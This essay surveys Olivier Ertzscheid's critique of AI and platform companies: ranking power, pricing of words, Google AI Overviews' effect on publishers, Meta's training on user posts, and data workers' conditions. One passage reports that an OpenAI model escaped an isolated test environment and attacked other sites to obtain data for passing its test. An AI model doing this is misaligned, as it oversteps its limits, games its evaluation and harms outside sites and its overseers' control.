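# Olivier Ertzscheid on the Economic and Political Power of AI Companies

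## Who is Olivier Ertzscheid, and what was his case against the platforms?

Olivier Ertzscheid (born 1972) is a French information scientist at Nantes University who writes about the power of the companies behind search engines, social networks and, more recently, AI. He treats OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as having both economic and informational power. These companies make generative AI, software trained on large collections of text, images or code to produce new material of the same kind on request. Ertzscheid sees generative AI as a further stage of the platform power he was already criticising in the 2010s. A platform is an online service, such as Google Search or Facebook, that connects users, publishers and advertisers and sets the terms on which they interact.

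### The blog and the books

Ertzscheid holds the post of maître de conférences, a permanent teaching and research position one grade below professor. His discipline, information science, grew partly out of librarianship. Researchers in the field routinely ask who indexes a document and who decides the order in which readers come across it, and in much of his work Ertzscheid asks the same questions of web companies.

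He does much of this publicly on his blog, affordance.info. "Affordance" is a term from psychology and design for what an object or setting invites a person to do, as a door handle invites pulling and a share button invites sharing. The blog's host is Framasoft, a French non-profit that promotes free software and runs alternatives to the big companies' online services. Ertzscheid has not left the big services himself, though. Each page of the blog links at the top to his accounts on Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and Instagram, and the publisher of his 2017 book introduces him as a lover of the web and of social media.

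Ertzscheid also blogs about his working life. In *Pourquoi le 10 améliorable est la seule solution raisonnable et légitime*, posted on 25 November, Ertzscheid (2026) sided with students who had been protesting for more than two months. He called the extra university places on offer derisory and complained that the supposed abolition of Parcoursup, the national online system for university applications, would only mean dropping the cover letter.

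Ertzscheid published a book on digital identity in 2013. For *Les classiques connectés* (2016), he wrote pastiches of classic texts, keeping the metre and rhyme where he could and marking his changes in italics, with a glossary at the back. He addressed company power at length in *L'appétit des géants* (2017), subtitled "Pouvoir des algorithmes, ambitions des plateformes" (the power of algorithms, the ambitions of platforms). C&F Éditions, a publisher in Caen, issued the 382-page book in its Blogollection series. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies the labour behind digital services, wrote the preface.

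The same publisher released Ertzscheid's *Le monde selon Zuckerberg* on 18 September 2020. It is a much shorter book, at 112 pages, and the publisher presents it as an account of disenchantment, about how technologies that their designers meant to be emancipating turned into a nightmare. It begins with seven "portraits" of people, including Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, followed by twelve "préjudices", or harms. In his review, *Le monde selon Zuckerberg. Portraits et préjudices*, the management scholar Gilles Rouet (2021) described the book as a synthesis of Ertzscheid's long observation of search engines and social platforms. It is therefore a fair guide to how he applied the longer book's themes to particular companies.

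### What the appetite is for

The appetite in the title of *L'appétit des géants* is for the record of what people do online. According to the publisher's back cover, people concentrate their digital activity on a few platforms, and effects of scale turn those platforms into worldwide companies that prosper without anyone controlling them. The companies feed their users' exchanges, relationships and social life into algorithms that rank and organise them, and so end up deciding what people see. The same data also helps anyone who wants to influence those people, whether to sell them something or to win their vote.

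The publisher calls this appetite insatiable, and the word fits because the process is a loop. What people see affects what they click on, and each click leaves a new trace that the company can use for the next ranking and advertisement. A larger platform collects more traces and also gives newcomers more people to meet.

According to the publisher's text, "we" brought these companies into being by doing everything in the same few places. Ertzscheid kept to this view in 2020, when he described Google's history as a path of renunciation. Rouet takes the phrase to cover both the founders and the well-informed users who put up with the result, in something closer to voluntary servitude than to deliberate subjugation. Including users makes the case harder to dismiss as a conspiracy theory, but it also invites the reply that people who choose a service and keep coming back may simply like it.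 Ertzscheid's answer has to lie in what happens after that choice, when the platforms' ranking takes effect.

### Why ranking is power

Ranking matters because attention is limited. Suppose the people and pages someone follows publish 1,000 posts in a day, and this person looks at 50 of them. Whoever orders the 1,000 has more or less chosen the 50. The other 950 are still there, but this person is unlikely to see them. Authors can protest when a censor removes their post, but they may never learn that a company has moved it from tenth place to four-hundredth.

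Newspaper editors have always chosen what goes on the front page, but a platform makes a separate front page for each reader, based on what it knows about that reader, and earns its money from advertisers. This leads to a question on the back cover of the 2017 book: what loyalty can anyone expect from algorithms that live on our traces and serve advertising or political influence? The order of items that suits the reader may differ from the one that suits the advertiser, and the reader sees only the result.

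In a passage of the 2020 book that Rouet considers central, Ertzscheid set out three changes that together explain how the order of a list came to matter so much. First, people took the place of documents. Social networks sort people as early search engines sorted pages, and a person has become, as Ertzscheid puts it, a document like any other. Second, following replaced navigating. Readers who once chose each next step by clicking links now follow accounts and wait for the platform to deliver. Third, smartphones made both habits permanent. Ertzscheid argues that for everyone to be able to consult everything at all times, everyone must also be available to be consulted and reached at all times.

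Berners-Lee didn't patent the web, and anyone who learned HTML, the language web pages are written in, could publish a page and link it to any other. On a platform, people publish by following the company's procedure. Ertzscheid argues that we are losing everything Berners-Lee invented and gave away for nothing in return. He overlooks a gain, since far more people can post on Facebook than ever learned HTML. But his complaint is about who sets the terms for publishing, and wider access changes little about that.

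### Google's answers and Facebook's quarrels

Google shows how the argument applies to knowledge. According to Rouet, Ertzscheid describes a company that has become less a search engine than an answer engine as it has grown. It uses the information it already holds about people to anticipate their queries, in tandem with its advertising business.

To take an example that isn't Ertzscheid's, someone with a sore back might type two words into Google. In the older arrangement, Google returns a list of pages, and the person opens a few, notices that a clinic wrote one and a mattress shop another, and makes up their own mind. In the newer one, Google completes the question before the person has finished it and puts an answer at the top. Google has then done the comparing for them, and has guessed what they want just when a mattress shop would pay to reach them. The service is quicker, which is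 presumably why people accept it, but they see less of what the answer left out. Ertzscheid was writing in 2020, before Google began to place AI-written summaries above its links, and his description fits those summaries better than it fit the search page of the time.

Ertzscheid uses Facebook as his example for politics, starting from its business model. He writes that Facebook exists only through its capacity to generate interactions, which are the source of its profit because its algorithms optimise how often people visit and how long they stay. Anger and provocation produce far more replies than calm agreement, so the platform favours what he sums up as "Clash, Clivage, Provocation et Polarisation" (clivage means division). In Rouet's account of the portrait, Zuckerberg had thought of getting involved on Hillary Clinton's side, but Facebook certainly helped Donald Trump to win.

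If Facebook's effects were the opposite of what Zuckerberg preferred, then its power comes from a rule for ordering posts that the company adopted for commercial reasons. That power does not require anyone at the company to want a particular result, and replacing Zuckerberg with a better-intentioned owner would leave the rule in place.

In the Facebook example, the claim that the company depends on interactions is better supported than the claim that it contributed to an election result. For the first, Rouet cites Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee turned whistleblower, who testified before France's National Assembly in November 2021. He takes her hearing as confirmation of Ertzscheid's analysis. But an insider's account of how the feed rewards quarrelling can't establish by itself that the feed moved enough votes to decide an election. It is plausible that Facebook contributed to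 the result, though how much is a separate question, and the argument about ranking doesn't depend on the effect being large.

### Users without a vote

This power is political as well as economic, partly because it affects elections and partly because of the standing it gives people. Ertzscheid describes Facebook as a mere gathering of two billion people that addresses them as users, not citizens, and does all it can to keep things that way because its revenue depends on it. Unlike citizens, who have some say over the rules they live under, users can only accept the terms of service or leave, and leaving is hard when everyone they know is on the platform.

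He also doubts that the companies will fix this themselves. In his view, their leaders have a fantasy of omnipotence, respond to every problem with more technology, and take a mechanical view of human rights and politics. According to Rouet, the book also says they have a Peter Pan syndrome, in which they keep collecting services and chances to grow while avoiding any regulation or break-up that would force them to behave as adults.

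Ertzscheid's alternative is fairly moderate. In the 2020 book, he calls for education and for regulation that citizens support and legitimise, and he speaks of a democratic emergency. In the 2017 book, he asks how to build social media and an independent way of reaching information that would not be subject to the ambitions of the big companies. Rouet is glad that Ertzscheid adds nothing to what he calls a sterile literature of technophobia.

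### What Rouet found missing

Rouet reviews the book favourably and praises its precise, jargon-free writing. His main objection is that Ertzscheid does not sufficiently explain affordance, the concept that gave his blog its name and underlies the second half of the book. Rouet thinks a short explanation would have been very useful, and he suggests basing it on the distinction between what is useful, what is usable and what people really use. He also finds the order of the twelve harms hard to justify, thinks Ertzscheid refers too little to his own earlier writings, and says the phrase "mafia attentionnelle", for the firms that compete for people's attention, is unexplained and surely excessive.

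The first harm Ertzscheid lists concerns affordance and is, roughly, that technical architecture creates uses. He compares Facebook to an extremely dense city that holds ordinary behaviour in an "uncanny valley" of social life, close to the real thing but slightly off. If architecture really creates uses, then a company that designs the feed governs conduct, and his case is very strong. The case becomes one of degree if architecture only encourages certain uses, because people can then ignore them, find workarounds or use the tool in ways its designers never imagined. Rouet recalls that sociologists first relied heavily on the notion of "use" and later criticised it, and he asks what has become of the user as an actor or a citizen. The book as he describes it leaves that question open. Yet the appeal to education and to citizens who behave as adults makes sense only on the weaker reading,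 where people still have room to act.

### From platforms to AI

Ertzscheid (2026) himself connects platforms to AI in *La fable et le mythe. L’IA et la fin des collectifs*. The online review AOC published the essay in July, and he reposted it on his blog on 20 September. Its title plays on Fable and Mythos, the names of two Anthropic models, which he takes as a reminder that AI is first of all a story people tell.

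Ertzscheid recalls three findings about platforms before he makes any new claim about AI. Sociologists traced racist and sexist biases in the algorithms to the people who built them, mostly young, white, well-off men. Others, including Casilli, revealed the invisible work of the moderators who review and remove harmful content. Researchers have also long known about linguistic capitalism, an economy in which companies put a price on words and sell them. Ertzscheid extends this idea from words to signs of every kind.

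In the same essay, Ertzscheid returns to two themes of his earlier books. He describes the platforms' appetite as a lopsided exchange, in which people collectively teach AI systems far more than the systems can give back to any one of them. On the user without a vote, he cites the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy for the idea that government by algorithm tends to replace political publics with calculated clusters of behaviour.

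The argument about ranking applies less directly to chatbots. A feed ranks other people's posts, and with some effort the reader can still find the one in four-hundredth place. A chatbot composes a new text, and there may be no list behind it to scroll through. That could give the company more control over what people see than anything Ertzscheid described in 2017, but the mechanism is different and needs its own argument. In his essay, he instead discusses AI's capacity to break up collectives, the groups whose members coordinate by rules, authority, negotiation, trust or learning from one another. He thinks critics of AI have mostly neglected this danger.

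## How does he say AI companies turn language and the web into money and power?

Ertzscheid takes the idea of linguistic capitalism from an article that Frédéric Kaplan, a researcher in digital humanities, published in *Le Monde diplomatique* in November 2011. Kaplan attributed Google's success to two algorithms, one that made it popular by finding pages that match a searcher's words and another that made it rich by giving those words a market price.

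### How a word gets a price

Each time someone searches, Google holds an auction among the advertisers who have chosen the words that person typed. Suppose two mattress shops, A and B, both want to appear when someone types "mattress". A will pay up to €2.00 for a click and B up to €3.00. Google also gives each advertisement a quality score, which depends partly on how likely people are to click on it. A scores 5 and B scores 3. Google multiplies the bid by the score to get a rank:

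- A: 2.00 × 5 = 10
- B: 3.00 × 3 = 9

A wins, although B offered more. A then pays only what it needs to match B's rank, which is 9 ÷ 5 = €1.80 a click. (The real auction has more ingredients, and the numbers here are invented.)

Google uses the quality score because it earns nothing from an advertisement that people ignore. If the scores were clicks per hundred views, B would bring in 3 × €3.00 = €9.00 per hundred views at its full bid, and A would bring in 5 × €1.80 = €9.00 at the lower price. So Google can charge A less than A offered and still earn as much as if B had won and paid its full bid.

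A word's price therefore has little to do with its meaning. "Mattress" is expensive because shops compete for people who type it, while "melancholy" probably costs next to nothing. Strictly speaking, Google sells a chance at one person's attention rather than the word itself, and an advertiser who pays for "mattress" one day has no claim on it the next. But Kaplan's main point still holds, because Google has a financial interest in what people type. Few advertisers bid on a misspelt word, so when Google corrects the spelling, it turns a worthless string of letters into one it can sell ads against. Kaplan saw autocomplete in the same way, and he worried that it would pull language towards the words that sell.

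Google has since gone further in that direction. In WNYC's radio programme *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, describes a search box that helps people formulate their questions and offers nuances they "might not have even thought to add". If Google helps to write the question, it also helps to choose which auction the question enters. Reid's description does not imply that the suggestions favour expensive words, and people would tire of suggestions that did so clumsily. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether Google suggests a nuance because it is helpful or because it is profitable.

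### From words to signs, and then to whole texts

Ertzscheid's own term, semiotic capitalism, dates from an October 2022 blog post. In semiotics, a sign is anything that stands for something else, so the term covers photographs, logos and drawings as well as words. Software that makes pictures from a typed description had reached the general public only that year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the post. People had mostly typed words to request things that already existed on the web, but now they could also use them to order new pictures or texts.

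Generative AI changes how companies make money from words. In Kaplan's economy, the searcher supplies the word and advertisers set its price. An AI company first gathers text in bulk from web pages, books and forums. It then trains a model to write by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of a text and adjusting it when the prediction is wrong. The company sells access to the model, often by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word. In one respect this is literally linguistic capitalism, because language is sold at a listed price, but that price doesn't depend on which words are used. The company makes money by collecting enough of everyone's words to produce more on demand, rather than by knowing which words buyers want.

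Ertzscheid (2024) took up this change at book length in *Les IA à l'assaut du cyberespace*, published by C&F Éditions in June and subtitled "vers un web synthétique" (towards a synthetic web). According to the blurb, tech leaders from Zuckerberg to Musk have given up on letting people talk to one another, or even to robots, and now want robots to tell people what to do, what to say and where to look. He had already accused the platforms of telling people what to do and where to look. Telling people what to say is newer, and a company whose software drafts emails, essays and search queries is much better placed to do it than one that only sorts them.

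### What people give and what they get back

In the essay on Fable and Mythos, Ertzscheid attributes to AI a "principe d'épuisement", or principle of exhaustion, which applies to language, signs, images and meaning. He expects everything that can be computed to be computed because a machine that can generate text is always available, rather than because computing is powerful. He compares the result to Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, an imaginary library of every possible book, which generative AI has turned from a fantasy into something anyone can set going. He thinks this makes people less determined and, except in a few precise contexts, gives them no new abilities. Programmers who now hand whole tasks to these systems would say that his exception covers many uses.

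"Exhaustion" could mean several things here, some more convincing than others. Language isn't used up the way oil is, since a novel remains on the shelf after a company has trained a model on it. Meaning could more plausibly be exhausted. In Borges's library the true books exist, but nobody can find them among the nonsense, and a web full of cheaply generated pages could have a mild version of the same problem. People might also stop writing for the open web if fewer readers reach them there, which researchers can at least measure.

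His other complaint, that the exchange between people and AI systems is lopsided, compares what everyone together puts in with what one person gets out. Public libraries and Wikipedia also hold far more than any one reader will use, and people don't consider them unfair. An AI company is different because it owns and controls the collected material, charges for access and can change the terms, while most of the people whose writing it uses have no say. This argument about ownership is stronger than the one about quantities, and it fits better with his older complaint that users have no vote.

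AI companies may also profit from language through the stories they tell about themselves. In *L'Intelligence artificielle comme nécrotechnie. Vers un dépassement des limites informationnelles anthropologiques*, Ertzscheid (2026) considers the suspicion that frightening news about AI is meant to persuade private or state investors to put still more money into the companies that say they can control it. He grants that this has often been the case, but he thinks a recent event ended the comforting theory that it was all storytelling. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked other sites to get data that would help it pass the test. The two readings are compatible, since a company can use a true story to frighten investors into giving it money.

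### Google and the sites it summarises

Google's AI Overviews are the clearest case of the exchange going wrong, because the people who supply the text also lose readers to the product made from it. Google launched the summaries in France on 22 July 2026, together with a conversational version called AI Mode. Lellouche (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, noted that this was two years after the American launch and described it as the end of the list of results. On the same day, Ertzscheid published a post titled "Google AI Overviews : Cronos dévorant ses enfants ?" In Greek myth, Cronos swallowed his children because a prophecy had warned him that one of them would overthrow him. The image fits because many websites grew with visitors from Google, but Google also depends on those sites, since it would have little to summarise without them.

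For most of the time AI Overviews has existed, site owners in practice had to let Google summarise their pages if they wanted people to find them through ordinary search results. PPC Land, a trade publication on search advertising, explains that Google treated AI as an integral part of search. A site can use a small file, robots.txt, to tell Google's crawler to stay away, but the same instruction governed both the ordinary results and the AI features. Owners could also forbid Google to show extracts, which limited what appeared in the summaries but made their ordinary results less informative too. A separate setting, Google-Extended, let them refuse the use of their pages for training and for some other Google systems, but it didn't cover AI Overviews. Google changed these controls only under pressure from the British competition regulator.

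EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, puts Google's share of the search market at about 90%, so publishers could hardly turn to another search engine. According to GESTE's *Déploiement d’AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026), a joint statement by three trade bodies, French publishers learned of the launch at the same time as the public. Journal du Net's *Google lance AI Overviews en France sans concertation avec les éditeurs* (2026) reported that they feared losing traffic and income.

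The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, followed the browsing of 900 adults in the United States in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to a results page without a summary and in 8% of visits to one with a summary. The subtitle of Platformer's *The Google study that told us what we already suspected* refers to this halving. They followed a link inside the summary about 1% of the time. Google chooses which questions get a summary, which limits the comparison. If it favours simple factual questions, people might have clicked less on those pages anyway.

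Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem with a field experiment that randomly assigned who saw a summary. Their draft, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, which they still call preliminary, is the best evidence so far that the summaries themselves cause the loss. According to GESTE, when a summary appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8% and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%.

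Publishers' traffic figures are consistent with this. Slashdot's *Publishers Are Losing Google Traffic As AI Answers Replace Links* (2026) cites an Axios report on data from Chartbeat, a company that measures audiences for news sites. Google Search traffic to publishers fell by 34% in a year. Over two years, small publishers, which have the least money to fall back on, lost 60% of their visits from search, while medium ones lost 47% and large ones 22%. These figures can't isolate the effect of the summaries, because many people also began asking chatbots their questions over the same period.

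Google disputes the general picture. A spokesperson called Pew's method flawed and its set of queries unrepresentative, and Reid wrote in August 2025 that the total number of unpaid clicks from Google Search to websites was relatively stable from year to year. She published no figures, but her claim could still be true, because Google and the publishers are counting different things. If summaries appear on searches that used to produce a quarter of all clicks, a 40% fall in clicks from those searches cuts the total by 10%, and about 11% more searching would make up the loss. Google also counts clicks to shops, forums and video sites, so the total could stay stable while a local newspaper loses readers.

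The summaries can also help readers. One of the first comments under the Slashdot story complains of articles with more advertisements than content, a problem familiar to anyone who has looked for a recipe online. Some of the lost clicks were visits people made only because they had to. That doesn't mean the summaries are good. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery audit the quality of the sources and the fidelity of the claims separately from the effect on publishers. Separating them makes sense, because a perfectly accurate summary leaves the reader with no reason to check and so may reduce visits to its source the most.

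The evidence supports the first half of the Cronos image, at least for publishers, since Google takes text from their sites and sends fewer readers back. It is less certain that Google is devouring them in the sense of killing them off. Google needs somebody to do the reporting, but it doesn't need any particular newspaper, because a summary can draw on whichever sites remain. A single publisher therefore has limited power to change things by withdrawing, as a competitor's page can replace its own. *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (Cohen and Davies, 2026) rejects opt-outs as the solution. If many sites close, Google will eventually have less to summarise, but every site will be harmed long before Google is.

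### Meta and its users' posts

Meta could get much of its material without crawling the web, because its users had been writing on its services for two decades. In April 2025 the company announced that it would train its AI on the public posts and comments of adult users in the European Union and on what they typed to its chatbot, but not on their private messages. Training would start on 27 May, and users who didn't want their data used had to fill in an objection form.

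A German consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, one of the grounds on which European data protection law allows a company to process personal data without consent, and it saw no less intrusive method that would work equally well. It also took into account that the posts were already public, so search engines could find them too, and that users could object or make their posts private. The court made this decision after only a summary examination, and the training was able to begin on schedule.

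The case closely fits Ertzscheid's account of the appetite for traces. People wrote those posts for friends or a local group, under terms they had little choice about, and years later the company found a second use for them. A form protects people who know about it, but it does little for someone who has never had an account and appears in a cousin's public holiday post. The court's comparison with search engines is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a search engine leads people to a post's author and a model trained on the post generally doesn't.

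### Language or the cloud?

The economist Cecilia Rikap, of University College London, starts instead with cloud computing, the huge data centres that Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out. She argues that power over AI lies above all with the owners of these data centres. In her account, they can control a start-up without owning it, because it depends on their machines, their money and often their sales channels. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is the standard example. Customers depend on these companies too, since they rent AI as a service and cannot see or change what is inside it.

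Her view explains why so few organisations have a leading model, which a focus on language can't. Much of the public web is available to anyone, and a non-profit called Common Crawl gives away copies of billions of pages. If text were enough, thousands of organisations would have a leading model, but few can pay for the computing. This is also why companies as prominent as OpenAI and Anthropic took money and computing from the giants they compete with.

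Ertzscheid explains better than Rikap what happens to the people on the other side of the exchange. A newspaper loses readers because Google runs the page where people look for things, and it would keep losing them if Google sold its cloud business. Meta got its store of posts from running social networks, and it became one of the richest companies in the world without renting computing to anybody. The two accounts share an important point, which is that large companies turn knowledge produced by many others into something they alone control. Rikap is thinking mostly of universities, start-ups and open-source programmers, while Ertzscheid is thinking of anyone who has ever written a post or typed a query.

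## What does he say about the people who work behind AI and those who work with it?

People who write posts and queries help make AI without meaning to. Others help make it for a living. Researchers call them data workers, and most work for subcontractors or for online platforms that pay by the task.

### Where people come into the making of a chatbot

A model that has only learned to continue web text makes a poor assistant and may reproduce abuse from that text. Before training, people label sample passages as hateful, violent or harmless, so that software can learn to filter out harmful text. After training, people write good answers to sample questions for the model to imitate. They also pick the better of two answers the model gives to the same question. The company uses thousands of these choices to train a second program to predict which answer a person would prefer, then adjusts the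 chatbot to score well on that program. Once the chatbot is in use, people check samples of what it writes and review conversations that the filters have flagged.

Some of this work is grim. People must sort and annotate thousands of crime scene photographs before an AI system can learn to write an autopsy report, according to an article by the journalist Daxia Rojas that Casilli reproduces in *New Report by AFP*.

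Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, divide data work into preparing data, verifying what a system produces, and impersonating the system, which means doing by hand what the software can't yet do. Content moderation is closely related to this work, though it is older than chatbots. Sarah T. Roberts, who studied commercial moderators in *Behind the Screen* (2019), sees a continuum from small tasks on platforms to large moderation sites that serve the major technology companies.

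### What he takes from the sociologists

In his July 2026 essay, Ertzscheid devotes one sentence to hidden labour. He describes moderators as "asservis" (subjugated) in renewed and aggravated forms of a capitalism marked by neo-colonial relations, and credits Antonio Casilli, Paola Tubaro and Roberts, whose findings he is using. He adds the strong word "asservis" and includes this labour in a wider account of what AI companies take from people.

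The surveys support parts of that sentence better than others. Tubaro and colleagues questioned workers in three Latin American countries, mostly through Microworkers, a platform where those workers were already looking for tasks:

| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers surveyed | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| Have a university degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Data work is their main income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
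| Spend the earnings on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | US$83 | US$112 | US$70 |

The Brazilians worked about 15 and a half hours a week on average, so they earned roughly US$1.70 an hour, though individual workers varied widely. Nobody knows the makeup of these platforms' whole workforce, and Tubaro and colleagues accept that their samples can't represent it. Still, the countries differed sharply. More than half of the Argentinians saved their earnings, and they valued the work because it paid in dollars. In Venezuela the average wage was US$138 a month, too little for a basic basket of food, and engineers were solving captchas to eat. "Subjugated" seems a fair word for someone who has no other way to buy food, but much less fair for someone topping up a salary.

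The term "neo-colonial" fits Madagascar best. Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) interviewed 147 workers and managers there and collected 296 questionnaires for *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*. The workers' clients were mainly start-ups in France, the former colonial ruler, and they kept tight control of the work and left few management posts to local people. In *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech’s AI ambitions*, published in The Conversation, Le Ludec and Cornet (2023) reported that most workers earned between €96 and €126 a month. In *The problem with annotation*, Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023) traced a canteen checkout terminal, among other products, to such workers. They concluded that AI of this kind moves service work abroad rather than abolishing it.

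Yet pay for these jobs in Madagascar is comparable to pay for other outsourcing work and relatively stable, according to *Where does AI come from?* (2025). Casilli and colleagues also warn against treating the whole trade as a copy of the old empires, since Latin American workers now depend mostly on clients in the United States, and some African firms work for China. France also has data workers, mostly women, and more than one in five of those surveyed lived below the poverty line.

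Ertzscheid also calls this labour invisible. Casilli objects to that word in Polytechnique Insights' *AI*, an interview about data workers. He prefers "hidden", because anyone who goes to Madagascar, Kenya or Brazil can meet the people who do it. The sociologist Clément Le Ludec, who published a book on these workers in October 2026, also holds us responsible. In his interview with Saliou (2026), *Ne pas voir le travail de données nécessaire à l’IA nous arrange*, he argues that not seeing this work suits us. Ertzscheid made a similar claim earlier, that "we" made the platforms what they are.

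### Pay and contracts since the Kenyan reports

In the best-known case, *Time* magazine revealed in January 2023 that Kenyan workers employed by Sama, a contractor, had earned less than US$2 an hour labelling harmful text for ChatGPT. OpenAI told the magazine that the labelling was necessary to keep violent and sexual material out of its products, and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Workers founded the African Content Moderators Union that year. In *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge traces the union to conditions at Sama.

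Subcontracting makes it hard to hold the client responsible. Former Facebook moderators in Kenya sued both Meta and its contractor, Sama, and Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and let the cases go ahead. The court didn't decide whether Meta had mistreated anyone, but its ruling made it harder for companies to use contractors to avoid lawsuits.

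More recent reporting gives little sign that conditions have improved for the lowest-paid workers. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found Kenyans still doing underpaid work on AI training, moderation and sex chatbots, and described a new Data Labelers Association's efforts to organise them. In Cameroon, the journalist Inès Marie Nga met "Boris", a student who labels data at night in an internet café that runs on an old generator during power cuts. Nga's report appeared in Le Monde diplomatique as *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026) and in Flamman as *Bakom AI-miraklet sitter Boris i mörkret*. According to the Swedish version, four hours of this work can bring in less than a dollar. Boris has no contract or social protection. An international survey published in 2018 put average earnings on such platforms at US$1.33 an hour in Africa and US$4.70 in North America, though Boris's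 case alone doesn't show that pay has fallen since then.

ITWeb reports that the platforms deny wrongdoing and point to their codes of conduct and ethical sourcing policies. A code may help if a client enforces it, but a worker without a contract has little power to make the client do so.

Meanwhile, companies have automated part of the rating. Anthropic, for example, has used models since 2022 to judge other models' answers against written principles. Demand has also spread to people with skills that software lacks. Posada (2026), in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, bases his account on 38 interviews, mostly with Venezuelans. But Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, notes that gig-style terms are now reaching doctors and lawyers.

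*Employés… à se remplacer* (Guillaud, 2026) describes a barber near Dallas who wears a waistcoat with five cameras while he cuts hair, so that robots can learn from the footage. He is fairly happy, because both his customers and a technology company pay him. A nail technician in the same scheme is warier. She earns more than the minimum wage for the recordings but thinks they are worth far more to the company, which will no longer need her once it has her know-how. Instawork, which supplies the equipment, answers that robots will still need human supervision and that maintaining them will create jobs.

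Ertzscheid's complaint about ownership fits these workers better than the picture of rich countries exploiting poor ones, which doesn't apply to them. The company pays once for skills it can go on using for years.

### Who decides what a good answer is?

The sociologists Ertzscheid cites on biased design, including Safiya Umoja Noble and Virginia Eubanks, showed how software can automate existing inequalities. He finds the bias unsurprising because such a narrow social group built the platforms. People tend to test a product on cases they can imagine, so a uniform team will probably miss faults that a more varied one would catch. But the team's make-up can't be the whole cause, since a model can pick up prejudices from its training text that none of its engineers share.

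Data workers come from many countries, but their terms of employment discourage them from correcting for this. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), which draws together research on data labelling, describes workers who set aside their own cultural judgement and guess what the client wants, because a wrong guess may mean no pay. A labeller in Caracas deciding whether a joke is offensive, for example, has good reason to ask what an American client would think. Interviews by Tubaro and colleagues support this, since Venezuelan workers said they research clients to meet their expectations. Hidden labour and biased design, which Ertzscheid presents as separate findings, are therefore partly one problem, because a company can hire people all over the world and still get labels that reflect its own opinions.

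### How an assistant could break up a team

Ertzscheid says most critics discuss AI's environmental impact or the skills that individual users may lose. He is more worried about how using AI affects relationships between people.

His argument starts from the constant availability of AI assistants, which he also expects to exhaust language. Because an assistant answers at any hour and nobody has to feel foolish for asking, people turn to it first, even when a colleague would know better. He calls this an availability bias. Psychologists use that term more narrowly, for the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, but his argument depends only on the observation that people use what is at hand.

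Collectives, however, depend on people dealing with each other. Colleagues rely on hierarchy, rules and negotiation, but they also adjust to one another as they work, and newcomers learn by doing small jobs at the edge of the group. Once people turn to the assistant first, they deal with each other less, and sometimes not at all. Ertzscheid puns that these dealings become a "tâche de fond" (a background task) when they should be "le fond de la tâche" (the substance of the task). The group loses the exchanges through which its members made decisions and taught one another, including their quarrels, which he counts as a way of learning.

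Suppose Clara joins an accounts office and doesn't know how to record a refund from a supplier. Without a chatbot, she asks Karim at the next desk. He explains it, mentions that this supplier usually gets the tax wrong, and realises that the office's written procedure confuses newcomers. The staff argue about the procedure at the next meeting, and the manager rewrites it. With a chatbot, Clara gets a correct general answer in ten seconds and Karim gets on with his work. But nobody warns her about the supplier, and the bad procedure stays in place. She also doesn't learn that Karim is the person to ask when the chatbot is wrong.

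Each loss is small, and Clara is right to want a quick answer. Any harm would build up from many sensible choices, much as Facebook's feed can promote quarrels without anyone at the company wanting them.

Ertzscheid calls the process "désintermédiation", the removal of go-betweens. That seems the wrong word, because Clara's question still passes through a go-between. An AI company has taken Karim's place, and the office now pays it for something colleagues used to do for one another. The change supports his larger argument about power, since the company gains a position inside the organisation.

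He is less convincing on hierarchy. *L'IA, une machine à dégrader le travail* (Godin, 2025) presents sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell's view that AI gives management tighter control over work that is getting worse. Data workers already experience something similar. In Madagascar, about half their pay was a bonus that depended on performance figures. If Carbonell is right, employees may deal less with each other and more with their boss.

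### What happens when people ask AI first

Some of the most direct evidence comes from a company Ertzscheid criticises. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some said they now asked its assistant, Claude, questions they would once have asked colleagues. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but thought they were getting better answers and learning faster. This closely resembles Clara's office, but employees of an AI company aren't typical workers, and their impressions can't show whether the teams worked worse.

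In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, which a cost-cutting manager could take as a reason to break up the pairs. But pairs with AI were more likely to produce the very best ideas, so having a colleague still helped. The experiment was also too short to detect the slow losses that worry Ertzscheid.

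His argument is stronger for looser groups. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public, with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter relative to those sites. Programmers may have got their answers faster, but fewer of those answers were public.

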